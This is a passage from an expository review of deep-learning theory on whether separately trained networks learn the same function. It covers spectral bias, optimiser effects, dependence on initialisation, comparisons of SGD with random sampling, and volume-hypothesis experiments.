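Other researchers have looked for a similar order of learning in ordinary networks, using several definitions of "simple". Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. This tendency is called spectral bias. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that only a small part of the space of possible weights produces fast waves, which connects the order of learning with the bias at random initialisation.

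They also added wave-shaped noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's best performance on clean labels, but high-frequency noise barely did, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise. Stopping training before it fit the high-frequency noise would therefore give a good classifier despite the noisy labels.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated how much longer networks take to learn fast waves than slow ones. In their theory, each training step shrinks the error in a wave of frequency k by a fixed proportion, which falls roughly as 1/k², so learning time grows as k². They tested four kinds of network on one frequency at a time and measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15, close to the predicted 2. When they trained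 a network on a sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14, it had fitted the slow wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole curve. That is a ratio of about 440, whereas the k² rule alone would give about 12, so this example illustrates that slow waves are learned first but is a poor test of the rule.

The theory assumes a very wide two-layer network whose weights hardly move during training, and data spread evenly over a circle or sphere. Even then, a slow wave is easy to learn only if the architecture can represent it. Without bias terms, the adjustable constants normally added to each neuron's input, the network cannot represent a wave of frequency 3, although it can represent one of frequency 4.

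Measuring frequency is harder for photographs, which have thousands of pixels. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) developed ways to do this and found spectral bias in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to give functions that were simpler near examples of each class, with lower frequencies there, but had higher frequencies overall.

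For classification, a natural simple function is a linear one. Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They measured the information that the network's answers F give about the true labels Y, then subtracted the information that remains once one knows the linear classifier's answers L:

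μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

If μ equals I(F; Y), the network's answers add no information about the labels beyond what the linear classifier's answers provide. In one task, a network had to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first performed as well as a linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%, so accuracy alone did not explain the overlap. The linear classifier kept its explanatory power even when training continued until the network fitted every example.

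Several linear classifiers perform equally well in that task, and Kalimeris and colleagues note that a network's initialisation could affect which one it learns first. They had to search for the linear classifier that best matched each network.

A third definition of simplicity concerns the data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest kept only the average image of each class and the way pairs of pixels vary together. The other two were more realistic and came from image generators. Refinetti and colleagues trained the same network from the same starting weights on the real images and on each imitation, then tested each trained network on real images. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on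 real images. With the more realistic imitations, this lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

They explained the order with a single artificial neuron. Its weights first lined up with the difference between the two class averages, then adjusted for how the coordinates vary together, and only later responded to finer details of the data. More of the data's structure affected the neuron as training went on, but its function did not become more complex in the usual sense, because it drew a straight boundary throughout.

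Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They shifted the pixel values in pictures of one class to match the range found in another. A dog edited to match goldfish still looks like a dog, with slightly reddish fur. Image classifiers tended to label such pictures as the target class between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, most strongly at about 512. The networks also became good at classifying artificial images that kept only averages and pairwise variation, even though the ones based on CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes to a person. They lost this ability later in training. Belrose and colleagues found a comparable early stage in language models, based on the frequencies of single words and pairs.

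Runs with different seeds probably pass through similar early stages, because the averages and pairwise variation they learn first are properties of the training data they share. By the end of training, though, the networks have also learned finer statistics, and they may differ on these even if their early stages were similar.

### Choosing among perfect fits

Training keeps changing a network after it has fitted every example, and the order of learning does not explain these later changes. The logistic loss, the usual measure of error for classifiers, keeps falling as the network's scores for the correct classes grow, so training keeps enlarging the weights. Soudry and others proved that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier settles on one direction for the weights. As *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts,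 gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

A two-point dataset shows why the starting weights eventually stop mattering. The point (3, 1) has the label "yes" and (−3, −1) has the label "no". Every gradient step moves the two weights in the direction (3, 1), so they always equal their starting values plus a growing multiple of (3, 1). As training continues, the starting values become a negligible share of the weights, and all runs approach the same boundary. But the multiple grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, so large starting weights can affect training in practice for a long time.

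When a network predicts numbers and is trained to minimise squared error, its starting weights can permanently affect the function it learns. Suppose a linear model has two weights and must return 2 for the input (1, 1), so any two weights that add up to 2 fit. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and training stops when they add up to 2. A run that starts with weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). Both fit the training example perfectly, but for the input (1, 0) the first model returns 1 and the second returns 1.5. In each run, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to the starting weights. If all the runs started close to zero, they would end close together, near the solution with the smallest weights.

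The maximum-margin result extends only partly to non-linear networks. It covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Their weights approach a direction that meets the mathematical conditions for a best margin. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that several directions may meet those conditions. In that case, the theory only narrows down where a run can end, and the starting weights can determine which of those directions it approaches.

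Some researchers study the flatness of a solution, meaning how little the error rises when the weights change slightly. Flat solutions tolerate rounding, so their weights can be written in fewer bits, which links flatness to description length. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) connected flatness with low rank for label-noise SGD, a kind of training that adds fresh random errors to the training labels at every step. The noise keeps the weights moving after they fit the data, and they drift towards flatter solutions.

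Suppose that two neurons, each of which cubes its input, must have outputs that sum to 2 on some training example. Each can output 1, or one can output 2 and the other 0. The sharpness is proportional to the sum of the outputs after each is raised to the power 4/3. This sum is 2 for the equal split and about 2.5 for the unequal one, so the equal split is flatter. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD with small enough steps reaches the equal split from any starting point. All the neurons then respond identically to each training example, so the matrix of their responses has rank one.

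The assumptions are demanding. The network has two layers with the outgoing weights fixed at 1, and its neurons apply functions such as x³ + x instead of ReLU. The training inputs must be linearly independent, so there cannot be more examples than coordinates in each input. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition because it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. In simulations with more examples than coordinates, the neurons gathered into several groups instead of one.

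Even where the theorem holds, runs from different starts can learn functions that differ on some new inputs. Each step moves a neuron's weights only along combinations of the training inputs. If there are fewer training inputs than coordinates, any part of the starting weights at right angles to all of those inputs never changes. Two runs will then agree on the training inputs and their combinations, but can disagree on a new input that isn't such a combination.

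### Adam and Muon

Engineers often replace plain gradient descent with Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as those with large ones. In the dataset with points at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), Adam makes both weights grow equally, so their direction approaches (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). On the new input (1, −2), plain gradient descent answers "yes" and Adam answers "no". With enough training, neither answer depends on the initial weights. Two runs could thus agree because they share an optimiser, even though another optimiser would lead both to a different answer.

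Vasudeva and colleagues extended the comparison to two-layer ReLU networks. In their artificial data, one class formed a single cluster and the other formed two, so the best boundary between the classes was bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary and that a simplified form of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed outgoing weights and a simplified loss, but ordinary training on 5,000 points showed a similar difference. The bent boundary was more accurate by just 0.32 percentage points.

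The proof also shows that, with simplified Adam, a neuron that responds to the two-cluster class turns towards one cluster or the other depending on its starting direction. In a wide network, about half of these neurons turn towards each cluster, so the network's decision boundary hardly depends on their starting directions.

On handwritten digits the difference was larger. One class consisted of zeros with a red patch in the corner, and the other of ones and twos with a green patch. When the colours were swapped at test time, networks trained with SGD were right 66.6% of the time and networks trained with Adam 86%. The SGD networks' predictions matched those of a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam networks. In another experiment the labels followed a complicated rule on eight input bits, but a single bit predicted most of the labels. The Adam networks reached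 97.9% test accuracy and the SGD networks 89.6%. Vasudeva and colleagues add that a simpler function can be better when the test data resemble the training data.

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, changes the order of learning more drastically. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix, splits each proposed change into patterns, and makes them all the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version on the two-layer linear network. All the patterns grow at the same rate, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to √s to complete. In the earlier example, the pattern of strength 1 would finish in about 58% of the time that the pattern of strength 3 needs, whereas plain gradient descent completes the stronger pattern first. Muon is fast because it avoids the plateaus, but it also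 skips the succession of simple functions.

To see what harm this does, Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input channels and seven output channels. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and every output channel required the same four answers. They trained linear networks on only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. SGD found a shared solution of rank 4 that worked on all 49. The simplified Muon fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank.

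They also trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. Transformers trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which they had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but those trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. In another experiment, each digit image had an added pixel that revealed its label. SGD learned to recognise the digit itself better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright, because a bright pixel is a strong pattern and SGD learns strong patterns first, whether or not they are useful. Dragutinović and colleagues say that Muon's effects at larger scales remain an open question, and that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD.

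### How long does the starting point matter?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the size of the starting weights affects a trained image classifier. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and using ten seeds for each setting. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. The gap was smaller with other optimizers, at 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon.

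These networks use batch normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, cancels much of the effect of larger weights on the starting function. But larger weights still make each SGD step smaller relative to the weights, so some of the gap may come from a lower effective learning rate rather than a more complex starting function.

Das and colleagues found that changing the training settings could remove SGD's dependence on the starting scale. With batches of 16, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the gap between starting scales from 22.8 points to 4.5. A learning rate of 0.01 with a strong penalty on large weights cut it to 0.3. With a well-tuned standard recipe, the gap disappeared and test accuracy rose to 94.2%.

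They explain this by adding up the effects that reduce the influence of the starting weights. A weight penalty of strength λ shrinks the weights by a proportion λη at each step, where η is the learning rate. Once these proportions add up to 5, the shrinkage alone has reduced the starting weights to e^−5, or about 0.7%, of their original size. The effect of random batches builds up in proportion to η² divided by the batch size, so a tenfold higher learning rate makes it build up a hundred times as fast. This is why many more steps at a low learning rate had so little effect.

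Das and colleagues compared average accuracies at different starting scales, so their results don't show whether two runs give the same answers to the same images. They found that Muon largely removed the effect of the starting scale. But in experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, Muon lacked SGD's tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. Reducing the influence of the start is therefore different from favouring simple functions. If separate runs trained with Muon turn out to agree, learning simple functions first cannot be the reason.

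## If one network is trained a million times, how many functions come out?

The most direct way to find out whether separate runs learn the same function is to train one network many times and count the different functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, with up to a million runs of the same network on the same data. They were testing a 2018 assumption by Valle Pérez and colleagues that SGD is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training data. If so, a function should turn up among trained networks about as often as among random networks that fit the data, and the bias that networks have before training would explain most of what they learn.

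### Trained networks and lucky networks

With two classes and 100 test images, a function is one of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of labels. Mingard and colleagues compared two probabilities for each list f, given a training set S.

P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a network gives the labels f after SGD has trained it on S from random starting weights. To estimate it, the researchers reset the weights, trained the network until it first labelled every training example correctly, and recorded the list of labels it gave the test set. They repeated this thousands or millions of times and counted how often each list appeared, leaving out runs that never fit the training data perfectly.

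The posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability of f among random weight settings that fit S. Sampling random weights until they fit 10,000 labels would take too long, so Mingard and colleagues calculated P_B with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks with random weights.

In a very wide network, the output for an image is a sum of many small random contributions, so it follows a bell curve over repeated draws of the weights. The outputs for two images are correlated because both images pass through the same weights. A formula based on the architecture gives the correlation for any pair of images, without drawing any weights. Standard probability theory then gives the distribution of outputs on the test images among networks that match the labels on the training images.

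For example, suppose outputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a positive output means "odd", and the only training image has a target output of 1. If a test image has a correlation of 0.9 with the training image, its output averages 0.9 among the networks that fit, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, and about 98% of those networks classify it as odd. If the correlation is only 0.2, the average is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.98, and 58% classify it as odd. To obtain a whole function, Mingard and colleagues drew outputs for all the test images together and noted which were positive.

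This calculation has an exact solution for squared error. Logistic loss required a further approximation, which tends to make probabilities too low, so the results were multiplied by a constant to compensate. The constant was 3.59 for one set of handwritten digits but 115,000 for a set of film reviews, so the results for squared error are more reliable.

They also checked the method on functions of seven bits, where direct sampling is possible. They drew 10^10 random weight settings and kept those that fit 32 of the 128 inputs. SGD found functions about as often as this sampling did, although with the logistic loss it found the most likely ones roughly twice as often.

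### A million runs on handwritten digits

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs each to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They trained it a million times with SGD on the squared error, and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process.

A few tens of functions, out of about 10^30 possible functions, accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same functions accounted for 90% of the random samples, and a function's probability under training typically differed from its probability under sampling by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the samples. On average, the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images, and the sampled networks misclassified 1.61%.

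The runs must have made most of their mistakes on the same few images, because high accuracy alone would not concentrate them on so few functions. If every image had the same 1.88% chance of being misread, independently of the others, it would take more than a million functions to cover 90% of the runs. Mingard and colleagues found that the chance of an error varied between images by many orders of magnitude, and that the images most likely to be misread had similar chances of error under training and random sampling. The most common function was wrong on one image, so part of the agreement between runs consisted of shared mistakes.

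The match between training and sampling is close only on a scale that spans many orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference looks small on that scale, but it could mean that a function making up 5% of the samples accounts for 0.5% or 50% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues therefore call the match first-order. It also covers only functions common enough to appear in a million draws. More than half of the 10^30 possible functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. The Gaussian process gives exponentially lower probabilities to functions with many errors, but Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD does the same across the whole range.

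They explain the match informally. P_B depends on the volume of weight space that produces a function, and P_SGD depends on how many starting points lead to it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a search that starts at random and stops at the first perfect fit will usually reach one of the largest regions. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, where natural selection mostly finds the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

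If this is right, the match should be worse when the volumes differ less. Mingard and colleagues reduced the differences by randomising 20% of the training labels. Only 24.3% of the training runs then ended at a function that also appeared in the samples. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for the sampled ones.

### Other networks, data and optimisers

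Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on several other tasks, all with two classes. They classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST using a convolutional network with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They classified film reviews as positive or negative with an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and radar signals from the upper atmosphere with a small plain network. The table gives the results for squared error.

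| Task | Training runs that ended at a function also found by sampling | Average test error, trained | Average test error, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 24.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |
| Clothing | over 99% | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| Film reviews | 77.0% | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| Radar signals | 99.8% | 4.59% | 5.41% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the number of runs varied. The film reviews had only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 samples, so many of the rarer functions had little chance of appearing in both. For the radar signals, sampling produced nearly every function that training produced, but these shared functions made up only 43.1% of the samples. Training therefore produced a narrower range of functions than random sampling did.

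Training runs agreed most on the clothing task, where a single function turned up in over 99% of 2,000 runs and over 99% of 100,000 samples. The average error was about 2%, so that function must have misclassified two of the 100 test images, and nearly every run made the same two mistakes.

As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, fewer functions made up 90% of the runs, and the match with sampling improved. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, functions found by sampling covered about 40% of the runs trained with Adagrad, a relative of Adam. Runs became more alike as they became more accurate, so the two effects are hard to separate.

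Changing the optimiser altered how often each function appeared. With the logistic loss and batches of 128 digits, average test error was 2.63% with Adagrad, 2.20% with Adam, 1.23% with Adadelta and 1.02% with RMSprop, all of which adapt the step size for each weight. Adam with batches of 32 gave nearly the same distribution of functions as RMSprop with batches of 128. With all four optimisers, functions that were likely under random sampling still tended to appear more often. The choice of optimiser affected accuracy, but the effect was small compared with the very wide range of probabilities across functions.

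Mingard and colleagues also compared the results with the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how infinitely wide networks change under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It predicted SGD less well than the Gaussian process did, even though the Gaussian process calculation leaves out gradient descent. Ten million samples from the neural tangent kernel did not include functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs on the digits, and it strongly favoured one function that misclassified two images. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process, so a comparison of average errors would not have revealed the difference. They suspected that the infinitely small steps were responsible, but had not confirmed this.

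### How alike are two runs?

Two training runs can learn different functions even if P_SGD matches P_B. Two fair dice have identical probabilities, but they show the same number only one time in six. How often two runs agree depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. If 40 functions shared 90% of the digit runs equally, two runs would learn the same function at least 2% of the time (0.9²/40), and more often if a few of the 40 were much more common than the rest. Even 2% is far more than the one chance in 10^30 for functions picked at random, but most pairs of runs could still differ on at least one of the 100 images.

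Mingard and colleagues calculated the share of runs that misread each test image. To predict how often a common function would appear, they multiplied the shares for the images it misread by the shares of runs that read the other images correctly. The predictions were close for both training and sampling, so errors on different images were nearly independent. Some images were harder than others for every run, but knowing that a run had misread one hard image barely helped to predict whether it had misread another.

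On familiar images, a run's errors were nearly independent of one another, so there is little sign that the runs split into groups that had learned different rules. If half of the runs had learned one rule for telling odd digits from even ones and half had learned another, a run that misread one of the images on which the rules disagreed would probably have misread the rest. The runs behaved more like copies of one classifier that decides a few doubtful images at random, each independently of the others.

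If errors are independent, the chance that two runs produce the same function depends heavily on the number of doubtful images. Suppose that three of 100 images are each misread in 30% of runs and that every run reads the other 97 correctly. Two runs agree on a doubtful image if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They agree on all 100 images with probability 0.58³, or about 20%. At most eight functions are possible, and the most common one, with no errors, appears in 34% of runs.

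Now suppose that the test set has 10,000 images of the same kind, 300 of them doubtful. The probability that two runs agree on every image is 0.58^300, or about 10^-71. A run produces the most common function with probability 0.7^300, or about 3 × 10^-47, so a million runs would almost certainly produce a million different functions. Yet the networks are no less alike than before, since two runs disagree on an average of 1.26% of the images in both cases.

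The size of the test set therefore affects whether two runs count as learning "the same function", but if we measure similarity by the disagreement rate, it doesn't affect whether they learn similar functions. Mingard and colleagues chose small test sets because they needed functions to recur. They note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required, so a function that appears once in a thousand runs on 100 images would correspond to one that appears once in a million runs on 200. They also removed the most common words from the film reviews so that some functions would be likely enough to turn up several times.

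### Ten thousand photographs

Counting functions this way would reveal little on a large test set, because every run would produce a different function. But the independence of errors can be tested at that scale. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer network with residual connections on CIFAR-10, a much harder task than telling odd digits from even ones. Jordan trained the network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths and recorded its answers on all 10,000 test photographs.

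After 64 epochs of training, the networks labelled an average of 94.42% of the test photographs correctly. If errors on different photographs are independent, the share of runs that mislabel each photograph determines how much accuracy varies between runs. The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 percentage points, and the actual one was 0.149. In one pair of photographs, 36.2% of the runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. For only five pairs in the test set did the actual share differ from the predicted one by more than two percentage points.

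After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.56 points instead of the 0.22 expected under independence, because some runs were more accurate overall than others. After 64 epochs, the runs were almost equally good. Jordan estimated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would vary by only about 0.03 points.

These figures also show how unlikely two runs were to give identical answers. A standard deviation of 0.145 points is 14.5 photographs out of 10,000. Its square, about 210, is the sum of ε(1 − ε) over all the photographs, where ε is the share of runs that misread each one. The probability that exactly one of two runs is right about a photograph is 2ε(1 − ε), so on average this happens for about 420 photographs, or 4.2%. If the errors are fully independent, the chance that two runs are right about exactly the same photographs is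 below about 10^-182. Small correlations could change the exponent considerably, but two runs would still almost never give identical answers to the whole test set.

### How far the match with random sampling extends

Jordan did not compare training with random sampling, so the evidence for the main claim about SGD still comes from easier tasks. Mingard and colleagues used two classes throughout, mostly used one training set and one test set for each task, and chose wide networks to stay close to the theory. A second set of 100 test digits gave similar results, though the function with no errors was noticeably more common. They also stopped most runs as soon as the network fit the training set perfectly, whereas engineers often continue. Training for another 64 epochs reduced Adam's test error on the digits from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the probabilities closer to those from random sampling,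 so the match on this task does not seem to be a result of stopping early.

A more serious limitation is that the sampling calculation assumes infinite width, while the trained networks were finite. Whether the match holds for ordinary networks is disputed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* objects that such approximations do not directly apply to finite, practical networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider the claim that training is exactly random sampling "likely false for real-world neural networks" but find weaker versions plausible.

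*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) sampled a finite image classifier using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the space of weights and is designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The network had 20 layers and trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Three separate sequences of samples, called chains, took more computation than 60 million epochs of SGD. The combined prediction of all the samples was more accurate than a single SGD network on ordinary test photographs, but less accurate on heavily corrupted ones. This suggests that the two methods differ, but it compares an average over hundreds of networks with one network, so it does not show how often either method finds a given function.

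*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that predictions from separate sampling chains agreed on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, but on less than 60% of the images in some other datasets. Some of this disagreement may arise because the chains had not fully explored the space of weights. If the rest is genuine, random sampling on a task this difficult also produces many different functions, and separate training runs would not agree even if SGD matched random sampling perfectly.

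## Would random sampling find the same functions as gradient descent?

Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same data, but their calculations for the random networks assumed infinite width. Other researchers have since sampled the weights of finite networks to test the volume hypothesis, the claim that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so any search would tend to land on them. "Volume" here means the probability that a random draw of the weights falls in a given region.

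If training finds each function in proportion to the volume of weight space that computes it, one could in principle calculate how often runs will agree from the architecture and the data, without training anything. For example, if two rules fit the training data and 99% of the weight settings that fit compute the first rule, two runs will learn the same rule about 98% of the time. But if the route through weight space matters more than volume, a different learning rate or starting scale could reduce the share of runs that learn the first rule from 99% to 50%, and two runs would then agree only half the time. Even if the volume hypothesis is true, it would not guarantee agreement, because many different functions may generalise well.

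### Guess and Check

The most direct test is an algorithm called Guess and Check. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network labels every training example correctly, and draws again if it doesn't. The draws are independent, so the result is a fair sample of the weight settings that fit. The method is extremely slow. If a random network's labels were like coin tosses, fitting 32 examples from two classes would take about four billion draws on average, and each further example would double that.

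Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that networks found by Guess and Check were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. According to their slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit those few images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good test accuracy.

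Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by training loss and compared sampled and trained networks only within a group. Multiplying a network's weights by a constant can make its loss arbitrarily small without changing any predicted label, so they first rescaled each layer to a standard size. Within a group, the two methods gave similar accuracy. According to the slides, SGD would look much better without the grouping, because Guess and Check mostly finds networks with a higher loss. So even on the original evidence, the typical random fit was worse than the typical trained network.

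For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. These also generalised about as well as SGD. But a search that builds on its earlier steps does not sample by volume, and they note that this result does not directly support the hypothesis.

### A handicap for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent tie between SGD and Guess and Check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, which gives much larger weights than engineers would choose. This doesn't affect Guess and Check, because doubling the weights of a layer in a ReLU network without bias terms doubles the outputs but leaves the predicted labels unchanged. It does affect SGD, because large weights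 give large outputs, and the loss is then close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. For instance, if the output for the correct class is 20 higher than for the other class, the logistic loss multiplies the gradient by about two billionths. Training then nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images.

Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNet networks for each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With starting weights of a standard size, SGD reached 96.3% and Guess and Check's accuracy did not change. Chance accuracy is about 50%, so the randomly sampled networks achieved roughly 70% of well-tuned SGD's improvement over chance. The architecture accounts for a good deal of the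 generalisation here, but the sampled networks still made more than four times as many errors as well-tuned SGD.

Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues standardised the loss. Chiang and colleagues had divided each network's output by the size of its weight matrices, which is reasonable for comparing networks of one architecture but distorts comparisons between narrow and wide ones. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, which relates the loss to the distance between the training images and the decision boundary. Among networks with similar loss, random fits became more accurate with width under the original measure but less accurate under the new one. Since the choice of measure could reverse the result, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy.

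By that standard, widening the networks improved SGD's results but made little difference to random fits. It also did not change the probability that a random draw fitted the data. Adding layers made random fits worse and left SGD's results the same or worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

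In a further experiment, the researchers started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but SGD nearly always improved their test accuracy, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. So, at least with no more than 32 training images, SGD left the regions where most of the volume lies and moved from typical fits to better ones that random sampling seldom finds.

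### Width and depth in a solvable case

Experiments on so few images cannot reveal much about large networks, but researchers can prove results about some simplified ones. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from limited measurements, such as a few of its entries. The network represents the table as a product of weight matrices. They proved that Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than chance. They also proved that it gets better as the number of matrices grows, until it is almost perfect.

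A product of two random matrices shows why random sampling works worse in wider networks. Each entry in the product is a sum of many small terms, one for each hidden neuron. As the number of neurons grows, the entries start to behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the known entries doesn't help predict the missing ones. Gradient descent from small weights avoids this problem because it builds up the strongest patterns first.

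Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the resulting table is nearly rank one. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is 2, 4 and the second begins with 3, the missing entry must be 6. When the true table also has rank one, a deep network that fits enough entries will therefore fill in the rest correctly.

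These theorems do not transfer directly to image classifiers, where Peleg and Hein found that depth made random fits generalise worse and width had no effect. Width probably matters differently because two similar images produce correlated outputs even in a very wide random network, whereas two entries in different rows and columns of a table have nothing in common. A strong bias towards rank one also helps only if the true table has low rank. Whether random fits generalise depends on how well the architecture's bias suits the task, so whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the architecture.

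### Measuring volumes without waiting for a lucky draw

Physicists have methods for estimating the volume of regions too small to hit by chance. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small network for separating points on interlocking spirals. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of volume. Among settings that fitted the training points, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

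Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks. They treated the weights like the positions of particles in a molecular simulation, with the training loss as part of the energy, and estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the largest volume generally had test results at least as good as those of well-tuned SGD. For a network with 362 weights and 250 MNIST training images, typical weight settings scored about 76% on test images, compared with about 68% for SGD. This advantage faded as networks grew wider, and the published version (2026) also describes it as more pronounced in narrow networks.

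So two careful studies reached opposite results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, and in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, evenly divided among ten classes. Their networks were binary, meaning that almost every parameter could only be +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 parameters and so about 10^22,866 possible settings. The researchers wanted to know how many of the settings that label every training image correctly reach each level of test accuracy.

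To find out they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings. It begins with the assumption that every combination of training and test accuracy has the same number of settings. At each step, the algorithm flips a few weights, typically between three and nine, and measures the new training and test accuracy. It accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(old)/g(new)),

where g is the current estimate of the number of settings with a given pair of accuracies. It then multiplies the estimate for its present position by a factor f.

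Suppose region X contains 1,000 times as many settings as region Y. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in X, but every visit raises the estimate for X and makes a return less likely. When the estimate for X is 1,000 times that for Y, the walk spends equal time in both. The ratio of the estimates then gives the ratio of the volumes without counting the settings in either region. The factor f starts at about 2.718. Each time the visits become roughly even, the algorithm replaces f with its square root to make the corrections finer. It stops after about 17 rounds.

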